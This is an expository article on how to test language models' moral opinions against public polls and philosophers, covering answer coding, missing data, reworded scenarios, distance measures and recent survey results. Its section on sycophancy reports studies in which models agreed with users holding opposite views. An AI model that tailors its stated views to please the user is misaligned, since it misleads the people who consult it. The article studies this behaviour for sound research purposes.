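The simplest way to code answers is with fixed rules. Scherrer and colleagues had a program look for an exact match with one of the options, then for common variations, and then for matching word stems. Rules like these are easy to repeat, but they can easily misclassify answers. Some small models started their answers by copying "I cannot" from the instructions and then produced random text. A program that searched for "I cannot" would have counted these answers as refusals, but the researchers noticed the problem and did not count them that way.

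Another model can also code the answers. Ranaldi and Pucci (2023), in *When Large Language Models contradict humans?*, matched answers against lists of phrases that express agreement or disagreement, and got comparable results when a model classified the answers instead. This is encouraging for coding simple agreement, but moral essays are harder because a model that shares the tested model's leanings might classify a one-sided answer as balanced.

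People interpret hedged answers better than automated coding does, but they are slow and may see what they expect to see. A reasonable compromise is to have two people code a random sample without knowing which model wrote each answer, then compare their codes with the automated ones. A few scattered errors in the automated codes do little harm, but errors that mostly favour one side will bias the result.

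### Refusals and "both sides" answers

A refusal is missing data, and so is an answer that sets out the arguments on both sides without reaching a conclusion, because neither shows which option the model favours. An answer such as "It depends on the stage of pregnancy" should have its own code, because it is a position that the options left out.

Researchers often drop the missing answers, which can greatly change the result. Suppose we ask a model 100 times whether abortion is permissible and get 40 yes answers, 10 no answers, and 50 responses that decline or give both sides. If we drop those 50, 80 percent of the remaining answers are yes, close to the 82 percent of philosophers who consider abortion permissible. But this assumes that the missing answers would have split the same way as the others. If every response had taken a side, the figure could have been anywhere from 40 to 90 percent.

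Scherrer and colleagues dropped invalid answers. Where a model gave no valid answer to one form of a question, they set the share to 50 percent, which treats a missing answer as indecision. This probably made little difference in their survey, because for most models only about 1 percent of answers were invalid. In the example above, counting each missing answer as half a yes would give 65 percent, which doesn't describe the model's behavior.

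Missing answers distort the results more when they cluster on certain questions. If a model sides with the public majority on 12 uncontroversial questions and declines to answer 8 controversial ones, its agreement rate is 100 percent on the questions it answered. If it had answered all 20, the rate could have been as low as 60 percent.

Dillion and colleagues had a version of this problem with Qwen, which gave usable proportions for only 81 of the 144 scenarios, even after they reran failed prompts. Those 81 might have been unusually easy or hard, so the team repeated the comparison on the 73 scenarios for which all their methods had worked with Qwen. Proportions were still the weakest of the direct methods, which suggests that the missing scenarios weren't the main reason for the poor result.

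### The dispute over reworded scenarios

A model may also answer a familiar question instead of the similar one it was asked. In 2023 Dillion and three co-authors reported a correlation of 0.95 between GPT-3.5's and people's ratings of 464 moral scenarios. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) suspected that the ratings matched only because the scenarios resembled the training text. They slightly reworded 30 scenarios in ways that greatly changed the meaning. For example, a man who cut off an elder's beard "to shame him" now did it "to shave him".

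A sample of 374 Americans rated either the original or the reworded scenarios, and four models rated both sets. On the originals, all four models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 or higher. On the reworded scenarios, the correlations were between 0.46 and 0.64. People's average ratings moved by 2.20 points on the scale from −4 to 4, while GPT-4o-mini's moved by 0.42. Those of Centaur, a model trained on about ten million human responses from psychology experiments, moved by 1.25, hardly more than those of the Llama model it was built from.

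Dillion and colleagues reply that many of the reworded scenarios make little sense. In one, someone rescues a tree from an injured kitten, and in another, someone closes an elevator door on an elderly mosquito. If a scenario confuses people, their average rating is a poor target for a model. Participants did find the reworded scenarios more confusing than the originals, and disagreed more about them.

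Half of the 144 scenarios in the 2026 study are new rewordings meant to be clearer. They vary factors that usually matter to moral judgment, such as how much harm someone causes and whether it was intentional. On the rewordings, the four models' answers correlated with people's at 0.89 to 0.95, compared with 0.97 to 0.98 on the originals. The average error was not significantly larger.

Dillion and colleagues also reanalysed the disputed scenarios and found that the models' error was 1.08 points larger on the reworded versions than on the originals. The gap fell to 0.63 points but was still statistically significant after they adjusted for how confusing people found the scenarios. It fell to 0.44 points and was no longer significant when they also adjusted for how much people's ratings varied.

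The objection to the kitten and the mosquito is good, but the reanalysis doesn't show that confusion explains the whole gap. With only 30 pairs of scenarios, the 95 percent confidence interval for the remaining gap runs from −0.21 to 1.08, which includes both zero and the original gap. Adjusting for disagreement may also remove part of a real effect, as Dillion and colleagues acknowledge, because models may be worse at scenarios that divide people.

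Some of the failures also occur on clear sentences. People gave an average rating of 2.60 to campaigning for the release of wrongfully convicted prisoners, and −1.35 when the prisoners were rightfully convicted. GPT-4o-mini's ratings were 3.86 and 3.81. Schröder and colleagues had told both people and models that surprising words were not errors, which makes it less likely that the model took "rightfully" for a typing error.

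The two studies are compatible, because models can follow most coherent changes of meaning and still miss a small change to a familiar sentence. The models that Schröder and colleagues tested, including GPT-4o-mini, are now old, and newer ones may miss fewer of these changes. Such misses matter for philosophers' questions, which are very familiar. To check for them, a tester could add a trolley case with nobody on the side track. If the model's answer is still hesitant about turning the trolley, it is probably a response to the standard version. A separate test, which Dillion and colleagues did not run, is to reword a question without changing its meaning and check that the answer stays the same.

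### The pull of a user's stated belief

Models tend to agree with the person they are talking to, which is known as sycophancy. Ranaldi and Pucci studied it with prompts in which a fictional user introduces themselves, gives an opinion and asks whether the model agrees. The philosophical prompts combined 109 topics with nine user identities, and other prompts covered politics and research on language technology. They swapped the order of "yes" and "no" to rule out a preference based on where an answer appeared.

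GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the largest Llama 2 model could agree with two users who held opposite views on the same topic. Mistral's models agreed less often, but still sided with the user about 72 percent of the time on philosophy and 62 percent on the other subjects. Leaving out the question "Do you agree?", which might itself encourage a yes, gave comparable results.

The effect was much weaker on questions with a correct answer, such as maths problems, where the more accurate models mostly ignored wrong hints. Moral surveys consist of questions without such an answer, so they are especially vulnerable to this effect. The models date from 2023 or earlier, and the percentages may not hold for current ones.

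To measure how a user's opinion affects the model's answer to a moral question, a tester can ask the question plainly, then as a user who thinks the act is permissible, then as one who thinks it is wrong. If the model answers "permissible" 70, 90 and 40 percent of the time, respectively, the user's opinion can change the rate by 50 points, and the 70 percent figure applies only to users who don't reveal their opinion. A tester can also reveal an opinion by accident, through a loaded word or an earlier message in the same conversation.

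### A protocol for a careful test

1. Copy the survey's question and options word for word. Decide in advance how to code refusals, "both sides" answers and "it depends".
2. Start a new conversation for every question. Record the exact model, the date, the temperature and any system prompt.
3. Ask for the model's own view. In a separate conversation, ask what proportion of the reference group would choose each option, and never score one as the other.
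4. Put the options in every order, add at least two rewordings with the same meaning, and ask each form ten times or more. Report the results for each form as well as the average.
5. Include a version whose meaning has changed enough that the answer should change too.
6. Ask some of the questions in free text, without forbidding refusals, and have two people code a sample without knowing which model wrote it.
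7. Repeat some questions as a user who holds each of the opposing views.
8. Report the number of missing answers for each question. Calculate the result without them, then with all of them counted for one side, then with all of them counted for the other. If the conclusion changes, the test hasn't settled the question.

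## Measuring how close the answers are

For each question, a researcher now has two sets of percentages, one for the reference group's answers and one for the model's. Researchers can measure how close these are in several ways, and the same model can look close to the public on one measure and far from it on another.

### The most common answer

The simplest measure counts the questions on which the model and the group have the same most common answer:

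agreement = questions with the same most common answer ÷ all questions

This is easy to explain, but it ignores the size of the majority. In Gallup's 2026 poll, 83 percent of Americans called birth control morally acceptable, and 49 percent said the same of abortion. A model that mostly answers "wrong" to both questions loses one point on each, even though far more people would disagree with it about birth control.

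The measure is also unreliable when a group is divided. Gallup found Americans almost evenly split on doctor-assisted suicide and on medical testing on animals. In such cases, chance may decide which answer leads in a poll, and therefore whether the model counts as agreeing with the public. Random guessing between two options would produce 50 percent agreement on average, so 60 percent agreement over ten questions does not show that the model shares the group's views.

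### Averages and correlation

When people answer on a numerical scale, researchers often compare average ratings:

difference of means = model's average rating − group's average rating

Suppose half of a group rates abortion 1 (never justifiable) and the other half rates it 10 (always justifiable). The group's average is 5.5. A model that always answers 5 is half a point from that average, although nobody in the group agrees with it.

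Averaging over many questions can also make errors cancel out. If a model rates good acts one point too high and bad acts one point too low, its average difference may be zero. Ignoring the minus signs before averaging solves this.

Correlation measures whether the model's ratings rise and fall with the group's from one act to the next. If *x* is the group's average rating of an act, *y* is the model's rating, and *x̄* and *ȳ* are their averages over all the acts, then

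*r* = Σ(*x* − *x̄*)(*y* − *ȳ*) ÷ √[Σ(*x* − *x̄*)² × Σ(*y* − *ȳ*)²].

A correlation of 1 means the points lie on a straight upward line, and 0 means there is no linear relationship. The ratings in this table are invented and run from 0 (completely wrong) to 10 (completely acceptable).

| Act | Public | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Telling a white lie about a present | 8 | 6 |
| Keeping a £10 note found in the street | 7 | 4 |
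| Missing a friend's party to watch television | 6 | 4 |
| Reading a partner's messages | 4 | 1 |
| Stealing from a shop | 2 | 0 |

The correlation is almost perfect, at 0.97, but the model judges every act more harshly than the public does, by 2.4 points on average. The public puts three of the five acts above the midpoint of the scale, and the model puts only one there. The correlation doesn't reflect this gap because subtracting the same amount from every rating leaves the correlation unchanged.

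Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) reports a similar result from a study led by Matthew Grizzard. His team compared two older OpenAI models' ratings of 60 situations with the average ratings of 940 people. The correlations were high, but the models' ratings clearly differed from people's in 52 of the situations. The models tended to rate good and neutral actions as better than people did, and bad actions as worse. One model used only nine different scores and the other used 16, whereas people's average ratings had 57 different values. This comparison is a little unfair, because an average over hundreds of people can take almost any value even if each person uses only whole numbers.

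Correlation also depends on how varied the acts are. For example, Dillion and co-authors reported a correlation of 0.95 in 2023, using scenarios that ranged, according to Schröder and colleagues, from yelling at a server to harming another person. A model can achieve a high correlation on such a list by rating violence as worse than rudeness. Its correlation would probably be lower for acts that people consider about equally bad, and most contested moral questions are closer to this second case.

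### Comparing the whole distribution

Other measures use the full response distribution. Let *h* be the share of people who choose an option and *m* the share of the model's answers that do. The total variation distance adds up the differences over all the options and halves the result:

total variation distance = ½ Σ |*h* − *m*|

*Emulate or Estimate?* (2026), a study of how well models simulate public opinion, calculates this distance for each question and then averages over questions. The distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no answers in common. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) describes it as the smallest fraction of answers that would have to change for the distributions to match. The percentages given earlier for repeated sampling and direct questions are fractions of this kind.

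This measure doesn't depend on how far the answers have to move along the scale. If 20 percent of a model's answers are "agree" when they should be "strongly agree", the distance is 0.2. It would still be 0.2 if those answers were "strongly disagree".

Earth mover's distance, also called Wasserstein distance, corrects this by multiplying the share of answers that must move by how far they must go. For each point on the scale, let *H* be the share of people who chose that option or a lower one, and *M* the same share for the model. With *K* equally spaced options,

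earth mover's distance = Σ |*H* − *M*| ÷ (*K* − 1),

where the sum runs over every option except the last. Dividing by *K* − 1, the length of the scale, keeps the result between 0 and 1, so that questions with different scales are comparable. *ChronoCulture* (2026) uses a version of this formula that also allows unequal spacing. On a five-point scale, moving 20 percent of the answers by one step now costs 0.05, and moving them all the way across costs 0.2.

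For these reasons, *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) prefers this distance for questions with ordered answers. In one of its examples, people's answers are spread widely over a ten-point scale, with 37 percent at 10. The model answers 5 in 90 percent of cases, which the study calls fence-sitting.

But earth mover's distance can be the same for a model that always takes a side and one that never does. In the earlier example, the group is split between 1 and 10. To match it, a model that always answers 5 would have to move half of its answers down four steps and the other half up five, an average of 4.5 steps. A model that always answers 1 would have to move half of its answers up nine steps and leave the rest, which also averages 4.5. Both models therefore have a distance of 0.5.

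The result also depends on the numbers the researcher gives to the options. For example, numbering the General Social Survey's four answers on sex before marriage from 1 to 4 makes the steps between them equal, but many people would consider the step from "always wrong" to "almost always wrong" much smaller than the others.

The Jensen-Shannon divergence comes from information theory. It compares each distribution with the average of the two. If *a* = ½(*h* + *m*), then

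Jensen-Shannon divergence = ½ Σ *h* log₂(*h*/*a*) + ½ Σ *m* log₂(*m*/*a*),

where an option with a share of zero adds nothing to the corresponding sum. Comparing each distribution with the average avoids a problem with simpler formulas of this kind, which can become infinite if the model never chooses an option that some people choose.

The square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence is more sensitive to rare answers than the total variation distance is. Suppose that on one yes-or-no question nobody says yes and the model says yes 5 percent of the time, while on another 50 percent of people say yes and the model says yes 55 percent of the time. The total variation distance is 0.05 for both questions, but the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.16 for the first and 0.04 for the second. This sensitivity is useful if it matters that the model gives an answer no person would give,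 but it makes the number harder to interpret. Like total variation, the measure ignores the order of the options.

Readers should check whether a study reports the Jensen-Shannon divergence or its square root, the Jensen-Shannon distance, because researchers abbreviate both as JSD. The same result looks smaller as a divergence (0.05) than as a distance (0.22). *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) uses the Jensen-Shannon distance for questions with unordered options and earth mover's distance for those with ordered options, which seems sensible.

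Some studies combine the measures. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports earth mover's distance and Jensen-Shannon distance separately, along with their average. The separate figures are more informative because the average doesn't show whether a model gets the spread of answers wrong or puts them at the wrong end of the scale.

A model can do well on correlation and badly on these measures. *How well do large language models mirror human cognition of word concepts?* compares people's and models' ratings of words on qualities such as how easily a word brings an image to mind. All four models' ratings of that quality correlated with people's at above 0.82, but the distribution of one model's ratings had a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.32 from the human distribution.

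### An example on capital punishment

The questions put to the public and to philosophers match well only on capital punishment. Gallup found in May 2026 that 52 percent of Americans consider the death penalty morally acceptable and 39 percent morally wrong. Another 6 percent volunteered that it depends, and 2 percent had no opinion. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 17.7 percent of philosophers accepted or leaned toward the view that capital punishment is permissible, and 75.1 percent that it is impermissible.

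The table compares these results with 100 answers to the question from an invented model. The "other" row also includes small amounts lost to rounding.

| Answer (percent) | Public | Philosophers | Invented model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable or permissible | 52 | 17.7 | 27 |
| Wrong or impermissible | 39 | 75.1 | 63 |
| Other | 9 | 7.2 | 10 |

The total variation distance between the model and the public is half the sum of 25, 24 and 1 percentage points, or 0.25. Between the model and the philosophers, it is half the sum of 9.3, 12.1 and 2.8 points, or about 0.12. The public and the philosophers are 0.36 apart.

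To calculate the difference of means, we can drop the "other" answers and count "acceptable" as 1 and "wrong" as 0. The mean is then the share of the remaining answers that are "acceptable", which is 57.1 percent for the public, 19.1 percent for philosophers and 30 percent for the model.

| Measure | Model and public | Model and philosophers |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | Different | Same |
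| Difference in share answering "acceptable" | −27.1 points | +10.9 points |
| Total variation distance | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| Jensen-Shannon distance | 0.22 | 0.11 |

This model is closer to the philosophers on all four measures. Earth mover's distance adds little here. With only two options, it equals the total variation distance. If we place "other" halfway between them, the model is about 0.24 from the public and 0.11 from the philosophers. Correlation can't be calculated from one question.

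The six years between the surveys hardly matter, because in May 2020 Gallup found that 54 percent of respondents considered the death penalty morally acceptable and 40 percent considered it morally wrong. The choice of poll matters much more. Pew Research Center's *Most Americans Favor the Death Penalty for Those Convicted of Murder* (2026) reports that in July 2026, 68 percent called the death penalty morally justified and 28 percent called it morally wrong, or 71 percent justified when people who didn't answer are excluded. Using the Pew figure would increase the model's difference from the public from 27 to 41 points.

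The wording is probably part of the reason, since Pew's question, unlike Gallup's, specifies "a crime like murder". Another reason is that Pew's respondents mostly answer online, whereas Gallup interviews people by telephone. Between September 2019 and August 2020, Pew ran telephone and online surveys at nearly the same times, asking whether people favoured the death penalty for murder. Support was 9 to 13 points lower by telephone. People may be reluctant to tell an interviewer that they support executions, in which case the online figure is closer to what they think.

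Support for the death penalty is also a poor measure of whether people think it is morally justified. Among Americans who oppose it, 26 percent still call it morally justified for a crime like murder, according to Pew Research Center's *Appendix* (2026).

In the same data, 57 percent of Americans with a postgraduate degree consider the death penalty morally justified and 40 percent consider it morally wrong. They are somewhat less likely than the public as a whole to consider it justified, but much more likely than philosophers. So if a model's answers reject capital punishment as often as philosophers do, they do not simply reflect the opinion of educated Americans, at least on this question.

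### Locating the model between the two groups

Two distances don't show whether the model lies between the public and the philosophers or beyond one of them. For a yes-or-no question, a simple ratio does:

position = (model − public) ÷ (philosophers − public)

Each term is the percentage who answer "acceptable", with "other" answers excluded. The ratio is 0 if the model matches the public and 1 if it matches the philosophers. A ratio above 1 means the model differs from the public in the same direction as the philosophers, but by more. A ratio below 0 means it differs from the public in the opposite direction. The ratio is an illustration, not a published measure.

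For the invented model,

(30 − 57.1) ÷ (19.1 − 57.1) = 0.71.

The model is about 70 percent of the way from the public to the philosophers. If Gallup's figure is five points too high or too low, the result is between 67 and 75 percent. With Pew's figure, it is 79 percent. The ratio changes less than the distance does because the public in Pew's data is further from both the philosophers and the model.

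A model that always answers "wrong" has a position of 1.5. Most philosophers also answer "wrong", and the model repeats their majority answer every time, so its position need not mean that its view is more radical than theirs.

The ratio is unreliable when the two groups nearly agree. Suppose 60 percent of the public and 62 percent of philosophers call an act acceptable, and a model does so in 50 percent of its answers. The model's position is −5, which sounds extreme for a model only 10 points from the public. If the philosophers' figure were 59 percent, the position would be +10. If the poll's margin of error is four or five points, a gap of less than about ten points between the groups is too small to divide by.

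Averaging the ratio over questions is a bad idea for the same reason. The average of 0.71 and −5 is about −2, which doesn't describe the model's position on either question. It is better to average the distances to each group and compare the averages.

### "Other" answers and models that never vary

Where the data allow it, researchers should separate "it depends" from "no opinion" in both people's and models' answers. Someone who thinks the death penalty is acceptable only for genocide has a view that researchers can compare, but someone with no opinion does not.

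Keeping "other" as a third option uses all the data, but agreement on it may mean little. The PhilPapers survey offered philosophers other answers, while Gallup's respondents had to volunteer them, so a difference in the share of "other" answers may come from the survey format.

Dropping "other" makes the two groups easier to compare, but the researcher should check how much this choice changes the result. The invented model's position would be 0.53 if all ten of its "other" answers had been "acceptable", and 0.79 if they had all been "wrong". The model is nearer to the philosophers in both cases, though 0.53 is almost halfway between the two groups.

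A model that always gives the same answer has the opposite problem. Its total variation distance from a group is at least 1 minus the share of people who give the group's most common answer. On the death penalty, the most common answer among Americans is "acceptable", at 52 percent, so a model that always says "acceptable" is 0.48 from the public. That is almost twice the distance of the invented model, which is only 0.25 away even though it usually says "wrong".

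This happens because total variation compares the spread of answers as well as their direction. It is the right measure for a researcher who wants a model to reproduce a poll, and it correctly penalises variance collapse. But a stated stance is more like one person's opinion, and anyone who gives a single firm answer is also far from a divided public. Gallup's respondents would each be 0.57 from the whole sample on average, so a model at 0.48 is closer than the average respondent. Comparisons of stances should put the direction of the model's answers first and treat the distance as additional information.

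To judge how far a model's answers are from people's, it also helps to know how far people are from one another. *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) compares how models and people labelled texts from the debates. The total variation distance between a group of models and the human annotators was 0.49, only slightly more than the 0.45 between two groups of the annotators. With broader labels, the models compared less well, at 0.32 against 0.19 between the annotator groups. These are labels for texts rather than moral opinions, but a researcher can make the same comparison with a poll by splitting its respondents in half at random and measuring the distance between the halves.

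The answers of two small groups can differ by chance even when both groups come from the same population. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* notes that the distribution for a group of 15 respondents is less stable than that for a group of 350. If we draw two groups of 15 people from a population that is evenly split on a yes-or-no question, the total variation distance between their answers will be about 0.14 on average. For two groups of 350, it will be about 0.03.

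### How many questions, and which ones

Asking a model the same question more times gives a more precise estimate of its answer to that question. If the true share of "acceptable" answers is 30 percent, the standard error (the typical size of the random error) is 4.6 points with 100 answers and 1.4 points with 1,000. But researchers usually want to draw conclusions about a model's moral views in general, and they ask only a small selection of the possible moral questions.

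Suppose we calculate the average difference between the model and a group over *N* questions, with *n* answers to each. Let *b* measure how much the true difference varies from question to question, and *w* how much single answers to the same question vary, both as standard deviations. If the questions are like a random sample of moral questions, then roughly

standard error of the average = √(*b*²/*N* + *w*²/(*N* × *n*)).

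Extra answers reduce only the second part. In an invented but plausible example, *b* is 30 points and *w* is 50 points, the maximum possible for a yes-or-no question.

| Questions | Answers to each | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 18.4 |
| 10 | 20 | 10.1 |
| 10 | 2,000 | 9.5 |
| 40 | 20 | 5.1 |

Collecting 20 answers per question instead of one is worthwhile, but going from 20 to 2,000 makes almost no difference to the error. Using four times as many questions halves it. There are only about two fair or roughly fair pairs of questions for Americans and philosophers, and with two questions the standard error would be at least 21 points however often we asked them.

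Real lists of questions are less informative than this formula suggests, because the questions aren't independent. A model that is permissive on one of Gallup's many questions about sex and marriage is likely to be permissive on the rest. Ten such questions may give little more information than two or three unrelated ones.

Researchers often estimate uncertainty with a bootstrap, which recalculates the result many times from random resamples of the data. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, for example, gives bootstrap 95 percent intervals for its distances. Resampling the model's answers shows only how much the result would change if we asked the same questions again, so generalising to other moral questions requires resampling whole questions. It is best to subtract the distance to philosophers from the distance to the public for each question, then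 resample those differences, because this compares both groups on the same questions.

No formula can correct for a biased choice of questions. Gallup's list includes nine behaviours that most Americans accept. A hypothetical model that accepts seven of them but condemns the death penalty and clothing made of animal fur would agree with the majority on 78 percent of the nine. On a shorter list of the death penalty, fur and gay relations, the same model would agree with the majority on one out of three.

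The mix of topics can also affect whether a model looks permissive. Democrats are significantly more likely than Republicans to accept 14 of Gallup's 20 behaviours. Republicans are more likely to accept three: the death penalty, wearing fur and medical testing on animals. A model with typical Democratic views would therefore look permissive on the full list and strict on a list about animals and punishment.

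Averages can make two groups that strongly disagree look alike. Excluding "other" answers, 57 percent of the public and 19 percent of philosophers answer that capital punishment is acceptable. On abortion, where the questions match only roughly, the figures are 54 and 86 percent. The groups are more than 30 points apart on each question, but because philosophers are less accepting of capital punishment and more accepting of abortion, the averages over both questions are close, at 56 percent for the public and 53 percent for philosophers.

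A researcher can limit these problems by choosing the questions before seeing the model's answers and by averaging within each topic before averaging across topics. The researcher should also publish the results for each question, so that readers can check whether one or two questions produce the overall result.

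## How models compare with the public

Most tests find that language models give more secular and socially liberal answers than the average person, but the models aren't permissive about everything. For example, *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?* (Pourdavood, 2026) found that Anthropic's Claude is more accepting of sex before marriage than the average person in any of 90 countries, and more opposed to the death penalty.

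### The Economist's test of 25 models

The Economist published the broadest recent comparison, *AI models' values are very different from most people's*, in June 2026. The magazine asked 25 models questions from the World Values Survey in English and placed the models on the survey's map of countries, which has secular values at the top and self-expression values on the right.

All but one of the models fell in the self-expression half of the map, according to the Italian news site Il Post's *I chatbot sono moderatamente progressisti* (2026). Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Flash scored higher on self-expression than Sweden, the highest-scoring country. On the other axis, the most secular model came from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and OpenAI's GPT models were more secular than Japan, the most secular country, according to the Czech news site Newstream's *The Economist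 zkoumal hodnoty modelů umělé inteligence*. A few models were near the English-speaking countries. The rest were far from almost everyone, according to the Condensed concepts blog post *Measuring the social, ethical, and political values of different AI models*.

Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, was an exception. Tunguz's *AI Worldviews* (2026) describes it as standing alone on the traditional side. *More biases of AI models* (2026), a post on the blog Why Evolution Is True that quotes much of Tunguz's article, reads the chart as placing Grok below nearly all countries on the secular axis but high on self-expression. If so, Grok's position is unusual, because most countries with traditional values are on the survival side of the map.

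The magazine also gave the models questions from the VOTER Survey, a regular poll of the American electorate. It adapted a method by the political scientist Lee Drutman to place the models on an economic scale and a social scale. Most models leaned left. According to Why Evolution Is True's reading of the chart, all of them were closer to people who voted for Joe Biden in 2020 than to those who voted for Donald Trump. Every model except DeepSeek V3.2 favoured affirmative action for women and minorities. The Grok models were nearer the centre on economics but as socially liberal as the others.

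Grok looks traditional on the map and socially liberal on the other chart. Both results can be right, because the map's traditional axis includes questions about national pride and the importance of God. A model can give conservative answers to those questions and liberal ones on the social issues that divide American voters.

Models that are close together on a chart can still disagree about particular questions. The Economist asked models whether very rich people usually deserve their success. Grok mostly agreed, ChatGPT partly agreed, Claude partly disagreed and DeepSeek disagreed. ChatGPT generally agreed that schools should teach children that gender identity can differ from biological sex, while Grok objected and Claude set out both sides without choosing one.

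A Washington Post test, which Il Post also describes, suggests that the lean is weaker in some products on questions about US politics. ChatGPT used arguments associated with the Democrats on all but one question, while Google's models gave answers acceptable to both parties more than 90 percent of the time. Grok gave left-wing answers in 40 percent of cases and right-wing answers in 33 percent, even though it was the most conservative model in The Economist's test.

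### Care, loyalty and authority

*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, by Peter Kirgis, tests moral judgment more directly than the cultural map does. It uses moral foundations theory, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues developed to explain why people disagree about morality. In the current version of the theory, people's moral intuitions rest on six foundations: care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. American liberals tend to give the most weight to care and fairness, while conservatives weigh loyalty, authority and sanctity about as heavily as those two.

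Kirgis gave 116 one-sentence vignettes to 21 models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Psychologists had already put the same vignettes to a nationally representative sample of Americans for a study published in 2015. Most describe someone violating one of the foundations:

- In a care vignette, a teenage boy chuckles at an amputee on the subway.
- In a loyalty vignette, an employee jokes with competitors about how badly his company did last year.
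- In an authority vignette, a girl ignores her father's orders and takes the car after her curfew.

In other vignettes, a person only breaks a social norm, for example by refusing to replace an old rotary phone. For each foundation, Kirgis calculated the average difference between the models' and the Americans' ratings of wrongness, which were on a scale from 0 to 4.

On average, the models judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more severely than Americans did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity less severely. The gap was widest for loyalty, especially among OpenAI's models. But the models ranked the foundations in roughly the same order as Americans did, so the two differ in emphasis. Most developers' models also rated breaches of merely conventional social norms less severely than Americans did, at close to 0, whereas xAI's and Meta's rated them at least as severely.

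Kirgis suggests that loyalty scores may be low because loyalty often conflicts with honesty, which developers train for. This could explain some of the ratings, but the vignette about the employee doesn't obviously involve honesty.

Most developers' larger and more capable models leaned further to the liberal side of the American average than their smaller ones did. Developers often change the training text and the post-training when they build a larger model, so this does not show that greater capability causes the lean. Kirgis accepts that his study can't identify causes.

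The size of the gaps is uncertain for two other reasons. The human ratings are about ten years older than the models, and Americans' views may have changed since. The study also calculates ratings differently for some models. For xAI's models and most of OpenAI's, it multiplies each of the three likeliest ratings by its probability and adds the results, without rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1. If the model gives any probability to the other two ratings, its score comes out too low. The error is probably small and can't explain the models' higher severity ratings for care violations, but it may slightly exaggerate how low OpenAI's models' ratings are for loyalty violations.

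### When people are divided

In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) compared models with the whole spread of people's verdicts instead of an average. They used a popular Reddit forum where users describe a conflict from their own lives and ask whether they were in the wrong.

The researchers collected posts from the second half of 2024. Models train on a lot of text from Reddit and might have memorised the forum's verdicts, so the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini rewrite each post as an ordinary dilemma. They then asked it three times whether the new version came from the forum and kept only the 7.2 percent that it never identified as coming from there. This left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 human verdicts, or about 32 each. Ten models judged each dilemma as many times as people had.

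For each dilemma, the team compared the share of people who called the behaviour acceptable with the share of each model's answers that did. The average gap was 25 percentage points for the best GPT models and about 28 for Claude models. Pooling the verdicts of all the models reduced it to 22. Giving the models personas with an age and gender typical of the forum did not reduce the gap.

The models' judgments were close to people's when at least 90 percent of commenters agreed. When commenters split almost evenly, the gap grew to about 34 points for GPT models. In these cases even the best models often settled on one verdict, usually "acceptable".

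Some of this decline is inevitable, because a model that always takes the majority's side will match a divided group less closely than a united one. So the result shows that models fail to reproduce people's disagreement, but not that they side with the minority. This still matters for users, because someone who asks a model about a divisive conflict will probably get a clear verdict and may not realise that almost half of the forum would have given the opposite one.

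Another part of the gap may come from the rewriting of the posts. The commenters read the originals, but the models read retellings that left out some detail. For example, if a retelling omitted a rude remark that swayed many commenters, the resulting disagreement could be mistaken for a difference in moral judgment.

Russo and colleagues also compared the reasons that people and models gave. They used a language model to identify the moral values in each explanation, then grouped 3,783 different expressions into 60 values. The models' ten most common values made up 81.6 percent of all their mentions, compared with 35.2 percent for people's ten most common. Nine values were on both lists, but the models mentioned them much more often, especially autonomy, which accounted for 22.3 percent of the models' mentions and 5.5 percent of people's.

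This suggests that models' answers include the considerations people most often mention but omit many of the less common ones. For example, people mentioned inclusivity and communication considerably more often than models did. But a crowd of commenters will give more varied reasons than one model answering the same question repeatedly. A better test would compare the model with one commenter who explained dozens of verdicts.

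The narrowness is partly due to prompting. When the researchers gave models a sample of the values that people tend to mention on the topic, alignment with people's verdicts improved by 64.3 percent. The people in this study are also Reddit users who enjoy judging strangers' conflicts, not the general public, so a model that differed from them could still be close to most Americans.

### Which public?

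Moral attitudes vary so much between countries that no model could be close to public opinion in all of them. On the World Values Survey's ten-point scale, national averages for how justifiable people consider homosexuality ranged from 1.12 to 9.02. A model that gives liberal answers will therefore be close to public opinion in some countries and far from it in others.

According to Pourdavood's summary of *Which Humans?* (2023), Mohammad Atari and colleagues gave several GPT models a battery of psychological questionnaires, including the World Values Survey. The models' answers clustered with those from English-speaking Western countries and Protestant Europe. Researchers often call such populations WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic). Yan Tao and colleagues found a similar pattern in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023), where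 they used ten survey questions to place five versions of GPT on the cultural map.

In 2023, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues found that models' opinions disproportionately reflected those of liberal, college-educated Americans, according to Pourdavood. The Economist's comparison of models with Biden and Trump voters had a similar result.

Pourdavood asked Claude Sonnet 4 to answer 55 questions from the World Values Survey, five times each, and compared its answers with national averages. The correlation was highest for Germany (0.86), the Netherlands (0.85) and New Zealand (0.84), and lowest for Libya (0.28). The United States came 14th, at 0.77, so it would still be too simple to call the models' values American. This fits the US position on the cultural map, which is closer to the survival side than those of Australia and the Nordic countries, as *Measuring the Machine* (2026) notes.

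Pourdavood also claims that Claude holds positions "that no human population holds". Claude's position was outside the range of the national averages on 31 of the 47 questions with enough valid answers. The table shows some of these 31 questions.

| Question and scale | Claude | Lowest national average | Highest national average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homosexuality (1 never justifiable, 10 always) | 10 | 1.12 | 9.02 |
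| Sex before marriage (same scale) | 10 | 1.12 | 8.83 |
| Death penalty (same scale) | 1 | 1.67 | 7.18 |
| Parents beating children (same scale) | 1 | 1.23 | 6.01 |
| Men make better leaders (1 agree, 4 disagree) | 4 | 1.73 | 3.69 |
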